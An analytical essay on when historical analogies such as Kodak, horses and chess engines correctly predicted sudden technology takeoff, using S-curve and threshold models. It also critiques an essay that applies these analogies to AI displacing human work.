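# When historical disruption analogies predicted technology takeoff and when they misled

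## The slow-then-sudden argument and how to score it

The slow-then-sudden argument is a common way to forecast technology by analogy. People who make it claim that a technology with little visible effect now will soon take over quickly, because earlier technologies did so after a slow start. They have made this claim about solar panels, electric cars, 3D printers and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

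The stock example is Kodak. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and co-founder of Singularity University, told the story in its usual form in the World Economic Forum's *How exponential technologies will disrupt the world* (2015). In 1996 Kodak was a $28 billion company with 140,000 employees. It had invented the digital camera about twenty years earlier but failed to see its potential. In 2012 it declared bankruptcy, and that year Facebook bought Instagram, a digital photo business with 13 employees, at a $1 billion valuation. "They didn't understand what exponential growth would look like," Diamandis said of Kodak, though the company was selling a digital camera by 1991.

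Writers who tell such stories often quote a line from Ernest Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*. When a character named Mike is asked how he went bankrupt, he answers, "Two ways. Gradually and then suddenly." Technology writers usually shorten this to "gradually, then suddenly". O'Reilly (2019), in *Gradually, then suddenly*, applied it to subjects ranging from cloud computing to gene sequencing. Blank put it at the top of *Blind to Disruption*, an essay about 4,000 American carriage makers, only one of which became a car company.

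Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. Some measured quantity, such as image resolution or cost per watt, improves steadily.
2. While the quantity is still poor, the technology is of little use and observers ignore it.
3. The quantity crosses a level at which the technology is good or cheap enough for a given use.
4. Use then spreads fast.
5. The older product collapses, and so do the firms that live by it.

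The *underlying metric* is the quantity being measured. For AI it may be a test score or *task duration*, the time a task takes a skilled person, which serves as a measure of the task's difficulty. The *threshold* is the level of the metric that matters for a given use. *Takeoff* is the period in which a technology goes from a few percent of its possible use to a large share, though writers on AI also use the word for a period of very fast growth in capability. The *incumbent* is the product, technology or firm that the new technology would replace.

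Any of the premises can fail even if the ones before it hold. Progress can stall, the people ignoring the technology can turn out to be right, adoption can stop at a niche, or an incumbent can survive by changing what it sells.

Even if all five premises are true of Kodak, applying them to a new technology requires a *reference class*, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares the new one. People who cite Kodak chose it knowing how it ended, and a forecaster who uses only famous collapses for comparison will always predict another collapse. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, noticed the same habit in arguments about forecasting itself, where writers who think it works list old forecasts that look prescient and writers who doubt it list failures.

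### Disruption and deception

The best-known business version comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who published his theory of disruptive innovation in 1997 after studying makers of disk drives. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) restates the theory in three parts. First, in many industries, products improve faster than customers' needs grow, so leading firms sell more performance than many buyers want, and a gap opens at the bottom of the market. Second, most innovations are "sustaining", meaning that they improve a product on the measures its main customers already care about, and incumbents usually handle these well. A "disruptive" innovation starts out worse on those measures but is smaller, cheaper or more convenient, and it finds its first buyers at the fringe. Third, incumbents hold back because the new product promises low margins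 and a small market, and their existing customers cannot use it.

In the Kodak story, Diamandis blames a failure to understand, whereas in Christensen's account managers can understand the new product and still have sound commercial reasons not to pursue it. This is why the theory interested people who ran good companies.

Christensen and his co-authors later narrowed the claim by treating disruption as relative to a firm's business model. They considered the internet a sustaining innovation for catalogue retailers, who could use it to do more of what they already did, but disruptive for shops. They also found incumbents that survived by setting up a separate unit free to pursue the new business. Popular use of the term, however, became broader. Christensen and colleagues counted 66,773 general-interest articles from 1993 to 2016 that used the vocabulary of disruption, compared with 133 in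 management journals, and they complain that many popular writers apply the word to any new threat.

Disruption theory concerns which firms lose and why, not when or how fast they lose. One of its standard cases is the steel minimill, a small plant that melts steel in electric furnaces. According to Ojomo's *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts* (2025), minimills entered the market in the 1960s with cheap reinforcing bar and reached flat-rolled and sheet steel only in the 1990s and 2000s. This was disruption in the full sense, and it took thirty years or more. Scholars have tested how well the theory fits its own cases, notably in *How Useful is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), but even a perfect fit would not show that disruption happens suddenly.

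The suddenness comes from the other popular version, in *Bold*, where Diamandis and Steven Kotler describe the phases a technology passes through once it becomes digital. After digitalization comes "deception", when growth is exponential but the numbers are too small to notice. They imagine Kodak's first digital camera at 0.01 megapixels, doubling to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, all of which look like zero to a casual observer. Once the figure passes 1, only twenty more doublings multiply it by a million, and the technology becomes visibly disruptive.

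Seven doublings do take 0.01 past 1, and twenty do multiply anything by about a million, but the passage gives no doubling time, so the twenty doublings might take ten years or sixty. The passage's "whole-number barrier" also depends on the choice of unit, since 0.01 megapixels is 10,000 pixels. A real threshold has to come from what the technology is used for. The lead designer of the chip in Kodak's 1991 camera told IEEE Spectrum that 1 megapixel was "a magic number" at the time, and the chip's 1.3 megapixels were enough for a sharp 5-by-7-inch print. The camera had passed the threshold for resolution, but it was nowhere near the thresholds for price and weight, since it cost as much as $25,000 and needed a 5-kilogram storage unit on a shoulder strap.

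### Three curves in one story

The Kodak story combines three trends that a forecaster could plot separately: the performance or cost of the new technology, its adoption, and the incumbent's sales. These trends are related, but their curves may have different shapes.

Unit cost often follows an *experience curve*, also known as Wright's law, falling by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. When few people buy a product, its cumulative production takes a long time to double, so its cost falls slowly.

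Adoption usually follows an *S-curve*, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a *ceiling*. The classic study is of hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began adopting in the 1930s. Griliches (1960) described change as slow at first, fastest at about the midpoint, and slow again near the final level. Combines, corn pickers and pickup balers followed the same pattern. The original study, *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), fitted a logistic curve, the standard form of the S-curve, to each state and crop district. It reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when adoption began, how steeply it rose and where it stopped. All three varied even though the technology was the same, and Griliches traced much of the variation to how profitable the seed was for farmers and for the firms that sold it.

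In chess, steady improvement in computer programs led to a fairly sudden switch in who won. Andy Jones said in *Horses*, a five-minute talk from 2025, that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for forty years. (Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the share of points the stronger one should expect.) By Jones's account, a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. Another 50 points barely changes the results when the gap is wide, but changes them a good deal when the two sides are nearly level. A steady climb in rating therefore produces a long stretch of human wins, a fairly short contest and then a long stretch of human losses, and the speed of the switch can be calculated from the rate of improvement.

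Jones's figures understate how long the switch takes. A 90% expected score corresponds to a gap of about 380 points, so going from a 90% score for one side to 90% for the other takes about 760 points. At 50 points a year, that is about fifteen years, not ten. The evidence that the underlying progress was smooth is stronger. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years.

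The incumbent's sales curve can mislead in both directions. Suppose a market grows from 100 units to 120 while a newcomer goes from nothing to 15. The incumbent now sells 105, more than before, and sees no trouble in its accounts. If the market later stops growing, the incumbent loses a sale for every unit the newcomer gains.

Accounts of the horse's decline give different dates. Jones, an early research hire at the AI company Anthropic, used the horse to make a point about AI. In Jones's account, engines got 20% better each decade for two centuries, and then about 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Blank says the horse population fell from 21 million to 10 million between 1900 and 1930. By those figures, more than half the horses had gone before Jones's collapse begins. Blank writes mainly about carriage makers, nearly all of which had gone by 1925. The claim that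 the car replaced the horse suddenly could refer to any of these declines, and it is much truer of some than of others.

### Four questions for every forecast

A forecast that uses the argument, or any other forecast of technological change, can then face the same four questions:

1. Did the change happen?
2. Was the date right?
3. Was the size right?
4. Was the change abrupt, and on which curve?

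For adoption, the last three questions correspond to Griliches's three numbers. The date is the curve's origin, the size is its ceiling, and the abruptness is its slope.

Evidence suggests that a forecast needs separate marks for whether an event will occur and when. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. It also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Marking each forecast only "right" or "wrong" would hide both results.

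The predicted number of buyers needs its own score because a forecaster can be right that people will buy a device but wrong by a factor of ten about how many.

Abruptness is the hardest to pin down, since "sudden" can mean a week or a generation. For adoption, the simplest measure is the number of years that takeoff lasts. For an underlying metric, the research group AI Impacts uses a stricter measure, the *discontinuity*, which is a single step equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, until a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. The group counts anything above ten years as substantial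 and anything above a hundred as large. By this measure, a steep S-curve may contain no discontinuity, because each year's growth can follow from the trend of the years before.

Anyone scoring a slow-then-sudden claim has to choose which curve to use before checking for a jump. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists eight possible measures, including cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton, the number of gins in use and the number of workers injured. Someone who looks through all eight afterwards has a good chance of finding a jump in one of them.

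Many forecasts can't be scored. Muehlhauser, who looked for lessons in old long-range forecasts for a grantmaking foundation, found that vagueness was one of the main obstacles. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, but it gave no number of users. It came true in one decade if wide access means thousands of people, in another if it means millions, and in a third if it means billions. By contrast, a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000 can be checked against statistical tables.

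A missing date weakens the slow-then-sudden argument even more than it weakens other forecasts. The argument treats a lack of visible effect as the normal early stage, so a year in which nothing happens seems to fit an undated version rather than count against it. In 2019, O'Reilly told readers to "expect meaningful change in the makeup of our food supply" and cited a meatless burger as the sign of it, but gave neither a year by which the change should happen nor the share of the food supply it should reach. Ojomo predicts that AI tools will move upmarket and displace incumbent approaches "over time", which may well be right, but it is hard to see what evidence could show it to be wrong.

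In his 2015 talk for the World Economic Forum, Diamandis said people had not yet seen one percent of the rate of change due in the next ten years. This can't be scored, because it gives a deadline but no unit for measuring change. He also predicted that by 2023 an average thousand-dollar computer would run at 10 to the power of 16 cycles per second. That prediction gives a year, a price and a speed, so it could be checked against a shop's price list.

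A date and a size still do not show how much skill a forecast took. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster can often be right by predicting only easy things, and that being right 50% of the time means something different if the forecaster was 90% sure each time than if the forecaster was 50% sure. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel later judged fewer than half of them good and timely. That would be a good result for long shots, but well over half of the predictions called "very likely" should have come true.

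A forecaster's score can depend heavily on how strictly the predictions are graded. Diamandis has repeated the claim that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts mainly by extending exponential trends, was right 86% of the time. Luu, who graded the old predictions of several well-known futurists, checked the list Diamandis cited and put the figure at 7%. Leniency about dates explains only a little of the gap. The 86% counts 12 of the 147 predictions as "essentially correct" although they were off by a year or two, but without them the figure would still be 78%. Most of the disagreement must be about whether the predicted things had happened at all, or on anything like the predicted scale.

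## How steady improvement can end in a sudden switch

The usual explanation for how steady progress can produce a sudden switch is that people choose a product by comparing it with another, and the result of that comparison can flip quickly even when both products change slowly. A small model makes this precise and shows what determines how fast the switch happens.

### The threshold model

When a new technology does the same job as an old one, its advantage, g, is the natural logarithm of its value for money divided by the old one's. When g is 0, the two are equally good value, and when g is −1, the new one offers about 37% as much value for money as the old. If the ratio improves by roughly 10% a year, g rises by 0.10 a year, and this yearly gain is called v.

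Users do not all switch when g reaches 0. Someone with a shed full of equipment made for the old product will hold out for a clear advantage, while someone who badly wants a feature that only the new product has will buy it early. Each user has a threshold and switches when g passes it. Suppose the thresholds form a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0, and let s measure its spread. If the bell has the logistic shape, which is close to the normal one, the share of users who have switched is

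share = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/s))

The share is 10% when g = −2.2s and 90% when g = 2.2s. Moving between those points requires g to rise by 4.4s, which takes 4.4 × s/v years. With v = 0.10 and s = 0.25, that is 11 years. In that example, the keenest tenth of users will accept a new product with 58% of the old one's value for money or less, and the most reluctant tenth want at least 173%. With half the spread, the switch would take five and a half years at the same rate of improvement.

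The wait before the switch depends mainly on how far behind the new technology started and how fast it gains.

| Starting value of g | Yearly gain (v) | Spread (s) | Years until 10% have switched | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 35 | 11 |
| −4 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 37 | 5.5 |
| −8 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 75 | 11 |
| −4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 69 | 22 |

A technology that has had little visible effect for about seventy years could therefore go on to take over in eleven years or in twenty-two. The length of the wait does not help predict the speed of the switch if the technology started far behind, but if the wait was long because the technology improved slowly, the switch will be slow too. Slow progress so far is, if anything, a reason to expect a slower switch rather than a faster one.

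### The Fisher-Pry model

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, reached the same curve without describing users. They assumed that a new technology's share grows in proportion to both the share it has and the share it has yet to gain. If f is the new technology's share, its yearly growth is k × f × (1 − f), and the solution is the formula above with k equal to v/s. Plotting the logarithm of f/(1 − f) against time then gives a straight line. A forecaster can draw that line through a few early points and read off the year when the new technology should reach 50% or 90%.

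Fisher and Pry wrote that the model fitted the data on a wide variety of substitutions "remarkably well". Mercure (2012), in *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes*, counts 17 pairs of technologies in their study, including synthetic materials that replaced natural ones, and all 17 followed the curve.

Fisher and Pry's model assumes that a technology with a few percent of a market will go on to take all of it. Griliches had let the ceiling for hybrid corn vary by district, but Fisher and Pry fixed theirs at 100%. Their fits show how fast successful substitutions happen, but cannot show how often a newcomer with 3% of a market succeeds.

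A good fit also does not prove that thresholds are at work. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) describes an older explanation of the S-curve, the epidemic model, which assumes that everyone has the same tastes, the product never changes, and people adopt it because existing users influence them. This model also produces a logistic curve.

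Woo and Magee's own data suggest that improvement matters. For 18 products that had reached more than half of their potential American users, from washing machines to hospital scanners, they compared the speed of adoption with the yearly improvement in each product's core technology, and found that faster improvement went with faster adoption. DVD players, whose storage technology improved by 27% a year, took three years to reach 10% of households and two more to reach 30%. Dishwashers, whose electric motors improved by 3% a year, took fifty years to reach 10%.

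The relationship between improvement and adoption speed was strongest up to 10% adoption, where improvement alone accounted for 45% of the variation in logged speed. Between 30% and 50% adoption, it accounted for only 15%, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Microprocessors improved by 36% a year, yet personal computers took eleven years to reach 10% of households and another ten to reach 30%. The threshold model also requires the rate at which a product's advantage over what people used before improves, but these rates are for a component, such as a motor or a chip.

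Woo and Magee found no general slowdown in improvement as adoption progressed, which also fits the model well. The S-curve therefore seems to flatten at the top because the technology runs out of new users.

### Jones's horses, chess players and new staff

Andy Jones's talk *Horses*, published as an essay in December 2025, applies this reasoning to AI. It uses horses and chess grandmasters as examples of incumbents that lost suddenly to steadily improving machines.

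Jones then describes answering technical questions from new staff at Anthropic. In 2024 Jones and other long-serving colleagues answered about 4,000 a month. That December the company's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, people were answering 80% fewer questions, and Claude was handling about 30,000 a month. Jones hopes that people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects them to get much less.

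The office example is the fastest of the three and the narrowest. It covers one task, which Jones says was only ever part of the job, at the company that makes the model. New staff did stop asking their colleagues, but they also started asking far more questions. Their colleagues had never answered anywhere near 30,000, so most of those questions were additional.

The chess example follows the threshold formula exactly, because the Elo system uses the same curve to turn a rating gap into an expected score. Researchers also fit this curve to AI success rates on tasks of different durations. In the Elo system, s is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 points. Going from a 90% score for one side to a 90% score for the other takes 4.4s, or about 760 points, which is about fifteen years of progress at 50 points a year. To do it in the ten years Jones allows, programs would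 have had to gain 76 points a year.

Match results suggest that the error is in the starting date. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. At Dortmund in 2000, the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against a field of grandmasters, and in 2002 Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz. So the leading grandmasters were roughly level with the best programs at about the time when Jones says grandmasters won 90% of games. If the two sides were level in 2001 and programs gained 50 points a year, grandmasters would have won 90% of games in about 1993, and programs would have won 90% in about 2009. The later date is close to Jones's and fits the lopsided results that began to appear in 2005, when the Hydra machine beat Michael Adams 5½ to ½.

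### How long the horse took to disappear

Jones's figures for horses are further from the record. Census counts in USDA's *Horses and Mules* put the number on American farms at 18.9 million in 1930 and 7.6 million in 1950, a fall of 60% rather than the 90% in Jones's account. The number did fall by nearly 90%, but over the longer period from 1920 to 1959.

The census count also differs from Blank's figure of 10 million horses in 1930, though mules may account for part of the gap because the census counts them together with horses. Most of the decline on farms came after 1930, as Jones says, but it was well under way by then.

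The table shows the census counts alongside an estimate from *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) of the share of farm pulling power that came from tractors.

| Year | Farm horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1959 (tractors: 1960) | 3.0 | 97% |

Tractors' share followed a logistic curve fairly well, though its growth slowed in the 1930s. It took about 32 years to go from 10% to 90%, three times as long as in the worked example with v = 0.10 and s = 0.25.

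The horse's decline was nearly steady when counted in animals but accelerated in percentage terms. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives falls of 44% in the twenty years to 1940, about 46% in the next ten and over 57% in the eight after that. These falls amount to a loss of roughly 550,000 to 700,000 animals a year in each period, and the percentages grew because there were fewer horses left.

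Two other curves were much more abrupt. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses off the farm fell from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925. On farms, investment shifted early. Horses still supplied most of the existing pulling power in the mid-1920s, but from then on they made up only 15% to 30% of new power, except in the worst of the Depression. In six important breeding states, the number of registered studs was typically less than a third of what it had been a decade earlier. Breeders had anticipated the decline, and Department of Agriculture officials were warning of a shortage of work animals.

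Horses live a long time, so their numbers fell slowly after breeding dropped. Their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12½ in 1935. In 1950, 54% of farms still had a horse or a mule. In 1920, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that the tractor would replace the horse in the 1920s, the 1930s or the 1950s, depending on whether "replace" referred to new investment, total power or farms without horses or mules.

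### Steam or petrol

In Jones's account, engines improved continuously over a long period and eventually overtook the horse. But steam engines did not displace horses on American farms. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes farms in 1900 as using steam for threshing grain and, in very few cases, for ploughing, while animals supplied most of the power. The number of horses and mules on farms rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920, as farming spread west.

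The petrol or diesel tractor replaced horses, and Steckel and White credit it with the mechanization of American farming, but it took several designs. The first petrol tractors copied the giant steam ploughs and could plough open ground but not work between rows of growing crops. Olmstead and Rhode single out the small Bull of 1913, Henry Ford's mass-produced Fordson of 1917 and the Farmall of 1924, the first general-purpose tractor that could cultivate row crops. Rubber tyres arrived on new models in 1932 and made tractors useful for hauling. Most farms could not do without horses until the early 1940s.

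The relevant record is therefore the last forty years or so of tractor design, since two centuries of engine progress are little help in predicting when the switch would come or how fast it would be. If the tractor's value for money relative to the horse had improved by only 20% a decade, the rate Jones gives for engines, v would have been 0.018, and with a spread of 0.25 the switch would have taken sixty years.

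Manuelli and Seshadri argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that tractors spread slowly because their quality was still improving and because horses, which needed more labour, became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose. A forecaster who tracked only horsepower would have missed the effect of wages.

### What makes the switch sudden

Having similar users is the most direct condition for a sudden switch, since the length of the switch is proportional to the spread of their thresholds. If everyone needs the same thing, the switch can be close to a single step, as with aircraft and missiles that either can or cannot cross an ocean. A note on jzhao.xyz about Jones's essay similarly argues that people wanted horses only for traction, so they had no other reason to keep them once engines supplied it more cheaply.

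Farms, though, needed traction for ploughing, cultivating, hauling and harvesting, and tractors became good enough for these jobs at different times. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with tractors also had horses or mules. Adoption also varied by region. By 1950, 72% of farms in the western Midwest had a tractor, compared with 19% in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

Users can also change to suit the technology, which the simple model leaves out. About a third of the Illinois farmers who said in 1916 that their tractors were profitable had enlarged their farms, by an average of 120 acres. Many tractor owners ploughed their neighbours' land for a fee, so a small farm could use a tractor without buying one. Olmstead and Rhode therefore criticise earlier studies that looked for a fixed farm size above which a tractor was profitable.

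The incumbent must also improve slowly, because v is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If the new technology improves by 10% a year and the old one by 5%, v falls to about 0.05 and the switch takes 22 years instead of 11. An old product can also compete on price even when its performance barely changes. As tractors spread, farmers needed fewer horses, and by 1925 the real price of a mature horse was less than half its 1915 level. Feed became cheaper too. In the four southern states just mentioned, horse prices had halved since 1920 even though only 1.3% of farms had tractors, so tractor adoption in the north helped delay adoption in the south.

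Missing complements hold back even a better product. A car needs passable roads, an electric car needs somewhere to charge, and the tractor needed stronger implements and a good way to attach them. A complement can spread quickly when the manufacturer can build it in. For example, rubber tyres were on 95% of new American tractors within six years of their introduction. A complement takes much longer to spread when it is a network that other people must build. According to *Dynamics of energy technologies and global change*, long-lived technologies in interlocking networks usually take the longest to spread. *The Automotive Road to Technological Change* found that motor vehicles replaced horses on American roads within a few decades, while substitutions in energy and transport systems took about eighty years.

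Finally, makers have to produce the new product fast enough, and owners have to be ready to give up the old one. In Mercure's version of the Fisher-Pry curve, the speed of a switch depends on how strongly buyers prefer the new technology, how quickly its makers can expand production and how long existing units last. If both technologies have the same lifespan and their production can grow equally fast, the new one goes from 10% to 90% of the market in a little under half that lifespan when all buyers prefer it. The switch takes five times as long when 60% prefer the new technology and 40% prefer the old one.

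Power plants last about fifty years on average, so even if every buyer chose the new technology, the switch would take more than twenty years. Mercure's time scale rests on the postulate that a technology cannot fall from 99% to 1% in less than one lifetime, and on the assumption that nobody scraps a working unit early. That assumption failed for city horses. Their numbers fell by more than 80% in five years, too fast for old age to explain, so owners must have been getting rid of animals that could still work. The new staff at Anthropic had nothing to scrap and no factory to wait for, which helps explain how their switch could take six months.

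## How film lost to digital cameras

Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) found that Kodak's managers expected digital photography to replace film, correctly predicted the decade when this would happen, and spent heavily on digital photography long before many people wanted to buy it. Their paper, *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, draws on Kodak's annual reports, regulatory filings and internal papers, and on interviews with 23 former executives and engineers who had worked there for almost 24 years on average. Its findings contradict the explanation given by Diamandis and many others, who blame Kodak's fall on a failure to see the potential of digital photography.

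### What Kodak expected

In the 1950s Kodak began working on ways to send pictures without sending the film. A camera it designed for spy satellites in 1956 developed its film in orbit, scanned it and sent the image to Earth by radio. In 1975 Steve Sasson, a Kodak electrical engineer, completed a portable camera that recorded pictures electronically at a resolution of 10,000 pixels. In his report on it, Sasson predicted a small colour camera with a removable, reusable memory. Its pictures would be about as sharp as those from the small cartridge film of the day, and people could send them over ordinary communication channels.

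Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it. The pictures were poor, the camera would have cost too much, and managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a screen. By 1978 Kodak was forecasting internally that digital technology would replace film sometime in the 2000s.

Doubts that digital cameras would replace film were reasonable for a long time. Sony showed an electronic camera, the Mavica, in 1981, and other makers followed. Ohkawa's *デジタル・スチルカメラの技術発展の系統化調査*, a history of the technology published by Japan's National Museum of Nature and Science, explains that these cameras took pictures meant for a television screen, and the pictures were too coarse to print well. Early digital models cost more than a million yen.

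In 1993 Kodak hired its first chief executive from outside the company, George Fisher of Motorola, and moved quickly into digital cameras. It made the QuickTake for Apple, which shipped 75,000 of them in 1994, and in 1997 it released the first one-megapixel camera for under $1,000. Consumers took up digital cameras later than Fisher had expected. "We thought that digital would come fast," he told Vinokurova and Kapoor, who attribute large losses in Kodak's digital division to this mistake. Fisher therefore overestimated the speed of the shift to digital in the 1990s, whereas the popular story is that Kodak underestimated it.

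Kodak eventually had the largest share of the US digital camera market, in 2004 and 2005, and ranked about third in the world, but it struggled to make money from its digital cameras. It filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012.

### When film gave way

*デジタルカメラ市場の確立過程とその展開* (Watanabe 2012), a study of how the digital camera market took shape, gives world shipments from the business press and from CIPA, the Japanese camera makers' association. The table also includes CIPA's 2004 total and its growth since 2003, both taken from CDRinfo.

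| Year | Film cameras (millions) | Digital cameras (millions) | Digital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 31.1 | 0.7 | 2% |
| 1997 | 36.7 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 1998 | 36.0 | 3.2 | 8% |
| 1999 | 33.9 | 5.4 | 14% |
| 2000 | 31.7 | just over 10 | 24% |
| 2001 | 27.6 | 14.8 | 35% |
| 2002 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 51% |
| 2003 | 16.3 | 43.4 | 73% |
| 2004 | 10.1 | 59.8 | 86% |
| 2005 | 5.4 | over 60 | about 92% |

World sales of digital cameras first passed a million in 1997, when shipments in Japan alone reached that number. Vinokurova and Kapoor date this to 1999, but by then sales were above five million. CEIC's *Japan Shipment*, a data series taken from CIPA, has 5.1 million for 1999, slightly fewer than the table. CIPA's records start in 1999, which may explain Vinokurova and Kapoor's mistake. With the correct date, the period in which Kodak was making digital cameras for a tiny market is two years shorter.

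CIPA's members are mostly Japanese, so the table leaves out many cameras. ClickZ's *Photography, Like Everything Else, Now Increasingly Digital* cites an estimate by the research firm InfoTrends that implies the world bought about 84 million cameras in 2001, twice the table's total. If most of the missing cameras used film, digital cameras overtook film cameras worldwide somewhat later than 2002. In revenue, digital cameras were already ahead in 2000, when by CIPA's count they brought in 438 billion yen, against 302 billion for film cameras.

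According to the table, digital cameras went from 10% of shipments to 90% in about six years, roughly a fifth of the time tractors took to make the same gain on American farms. The switch also followed Fisher and Pry's substitution curve closely. A curve fitted to the shares for 1996 to 1999 reaches 50% in about 2002 and 90% in about 2005, which matches what happened. Earlier forecasts would have been less reliable, because there was almost no data to fit before 1996, and a forecaster with only the first two of those years would have expected digital cameras to take half the market by 2000.

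Single-lens reflex cameras, which professionals and keen amateurs use, switched to digital later and faster. Digital models made up 26% of shipments in 2003 and 87% in 2005. Watanabe credits a Canon model that cost about 138,000 yen in 2003 with opening the amateur market. Nikon had surprised the market in 1999 with a professional model at 650,000 yen, when comparable cameras cost about two million. A large price cut can lead a group of similar users to switch at nearly the same time.

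Resolution improved unevenly, not in the steady doublings that Diamandis and Kotler imagined for Kodak's pixels. It rose from 10,000 pixels in Sasson's camera to 280,000 in Sony's 1981 prototype, but typical consumer models still had only 350,000 to 400,000 in the mid-1990s. It then reached one million in 1998, two million in 1999 and three million in 2000. Prices fell during the years when resolution barely changed. Fujifilm sold a 390,000-pixel camera for 680,000 yen in 1991. Casio's QV-10, with fewer pixels, cost 65,000 yen in 1995 and started the consumer market. It succeeded as a way of getting pictures into a personal computer, for which its resolution was good enough, rather than as a substitute for a film camera. These launch prices are too few, and the cameras too different, to show whether there was a discontinuity in cost.

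The abrupt change came in shipments of film cameras, not digital ones. Film camera shipments rose until 1997, two years after the QV-10 appeared, and in 2000 they were still at 86% of their peak. They then fell by 14% in 2002, 31% in 2003, 38% in 2004 and 47% in 2005. Film sales held up a little longer because people kept using the cameras they owned. Japanese shipments of film were about 460 million rolls in 2000, slightly more than in 1998, and about 310 million in 2003.

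### Why foresight did not save Kodak

Kodak made its money from film, and it had nothing equally profitable to sell in digital photography. George Eastman, its founder, estimated that every camera would lead to sales of at least twenty rolls, so the company could sell cameras cheaply and earn its profit afterwards. Someone who bought a digital camera might never buy anything from Kodak again. Kodak tried to replace the lost film income by charging other camera makers to use its patents. Antonio Perez, who became chief executive in 2005, then bet on inkjet printers, priced about $50 above competing models, with ink at half the usual price. Kodak ran short of cash for the plan because it was also paying to close film factories.

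Film had also kept competitors out because it was hard to make. Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, describes how Kodak coated rolls of plastic five feet wide with up to 24 layers of chemicals, at 300 feet a minute and in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could do this well enough, and on a large enough scale, to seriously challenge Kodak. But a good engineer could build a digital camera from parts that suppliers would sell to anyone, according to Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003.

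That description fits the first few years best. Watanabe counts 14 companies that entered or re-entered the market between 1995 and 1997, including the games company Sega, and many left after a single model. As resolution rose, lenses, sensors and image processors became harder to make, and by 2002 five Japanese companies had 76% of the world market. Ogawa, in *デジタルカメラとＤＶＤの標準化ビジネスモデル*, argues that digital cameras, unlike DVD players, kept a closed design in which the maker had to fit the parts to one another, and that this helped Japanese companies keep their lead for more than ten years. So barriers to entry returned, but they no longer favoured a company whose main strength was chemistry. Kodak invented the colour filter used on virtually every colour image sensor, yet Shih thinks it had little hope of competing as a large-scale supplier of the sensors themselves.

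The film business was also expensive to shrink. Film has a limited shelf life, so Kodak could not make several years' supply at once. Shih recalls one type of film that sold less in a whole year than a single production run produced. Shorter runs wasted more material and setup time, and smaller machines would have meant investing in a dying product. Dropping the less popular films pushed photographers towards digital and left fewer products to cover the factories' fixed costs. Film for cinema prints covered much of those costs until cinemas switched to digital projectors, after which Kodak could not cut costs quickly enough.

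Phones then destroyed most of the digital camera market that Kodak had fought to enter, but adding cameras to phones was not enough by itself. Imaging Resource (2008), in a report on a trade conference that year, gives an estimate of about 700 million camera phones for 2007 and expects fewer than 200 million digital cameras in 2008. Digital camera shipments still rose to a record 121.5 million in 2010. They remained above 115 million in 2011, according to Statista's *CIPA companies' shipments of digital still cameras worldwide from 1999 to 2023* (2024). They then fell to 98.1 million in 2012 and 62.8 million in 2013, according to Inside Imaging, and to 43.4 million in 2014, according to Konno's *デジタルカメラ市場の一考察* (2015). Konno attributes the fall to smartphones with better sensors and photo software, and to the spread of social networks. By 2023 shipments were down to 7.7 million, 94% below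 the peak.

The timing does not quite fit Shih's account, in which smartphones destroyed Kodak's leading position soon after the company had built it. Kodak had 14% of world digital camera shipments in 2005 but only 8% of compact cameras in 2010, when the market peaked. The two figures come from different surveys, but they suggest that other camera makers had taken much of Kodak's share before smartphones cut into sales. The rise of smartphones explains why digital cameras could not have supported Kodak for long, but much less about why the company went bankrupt in 2012, just after two of the industry's best years.

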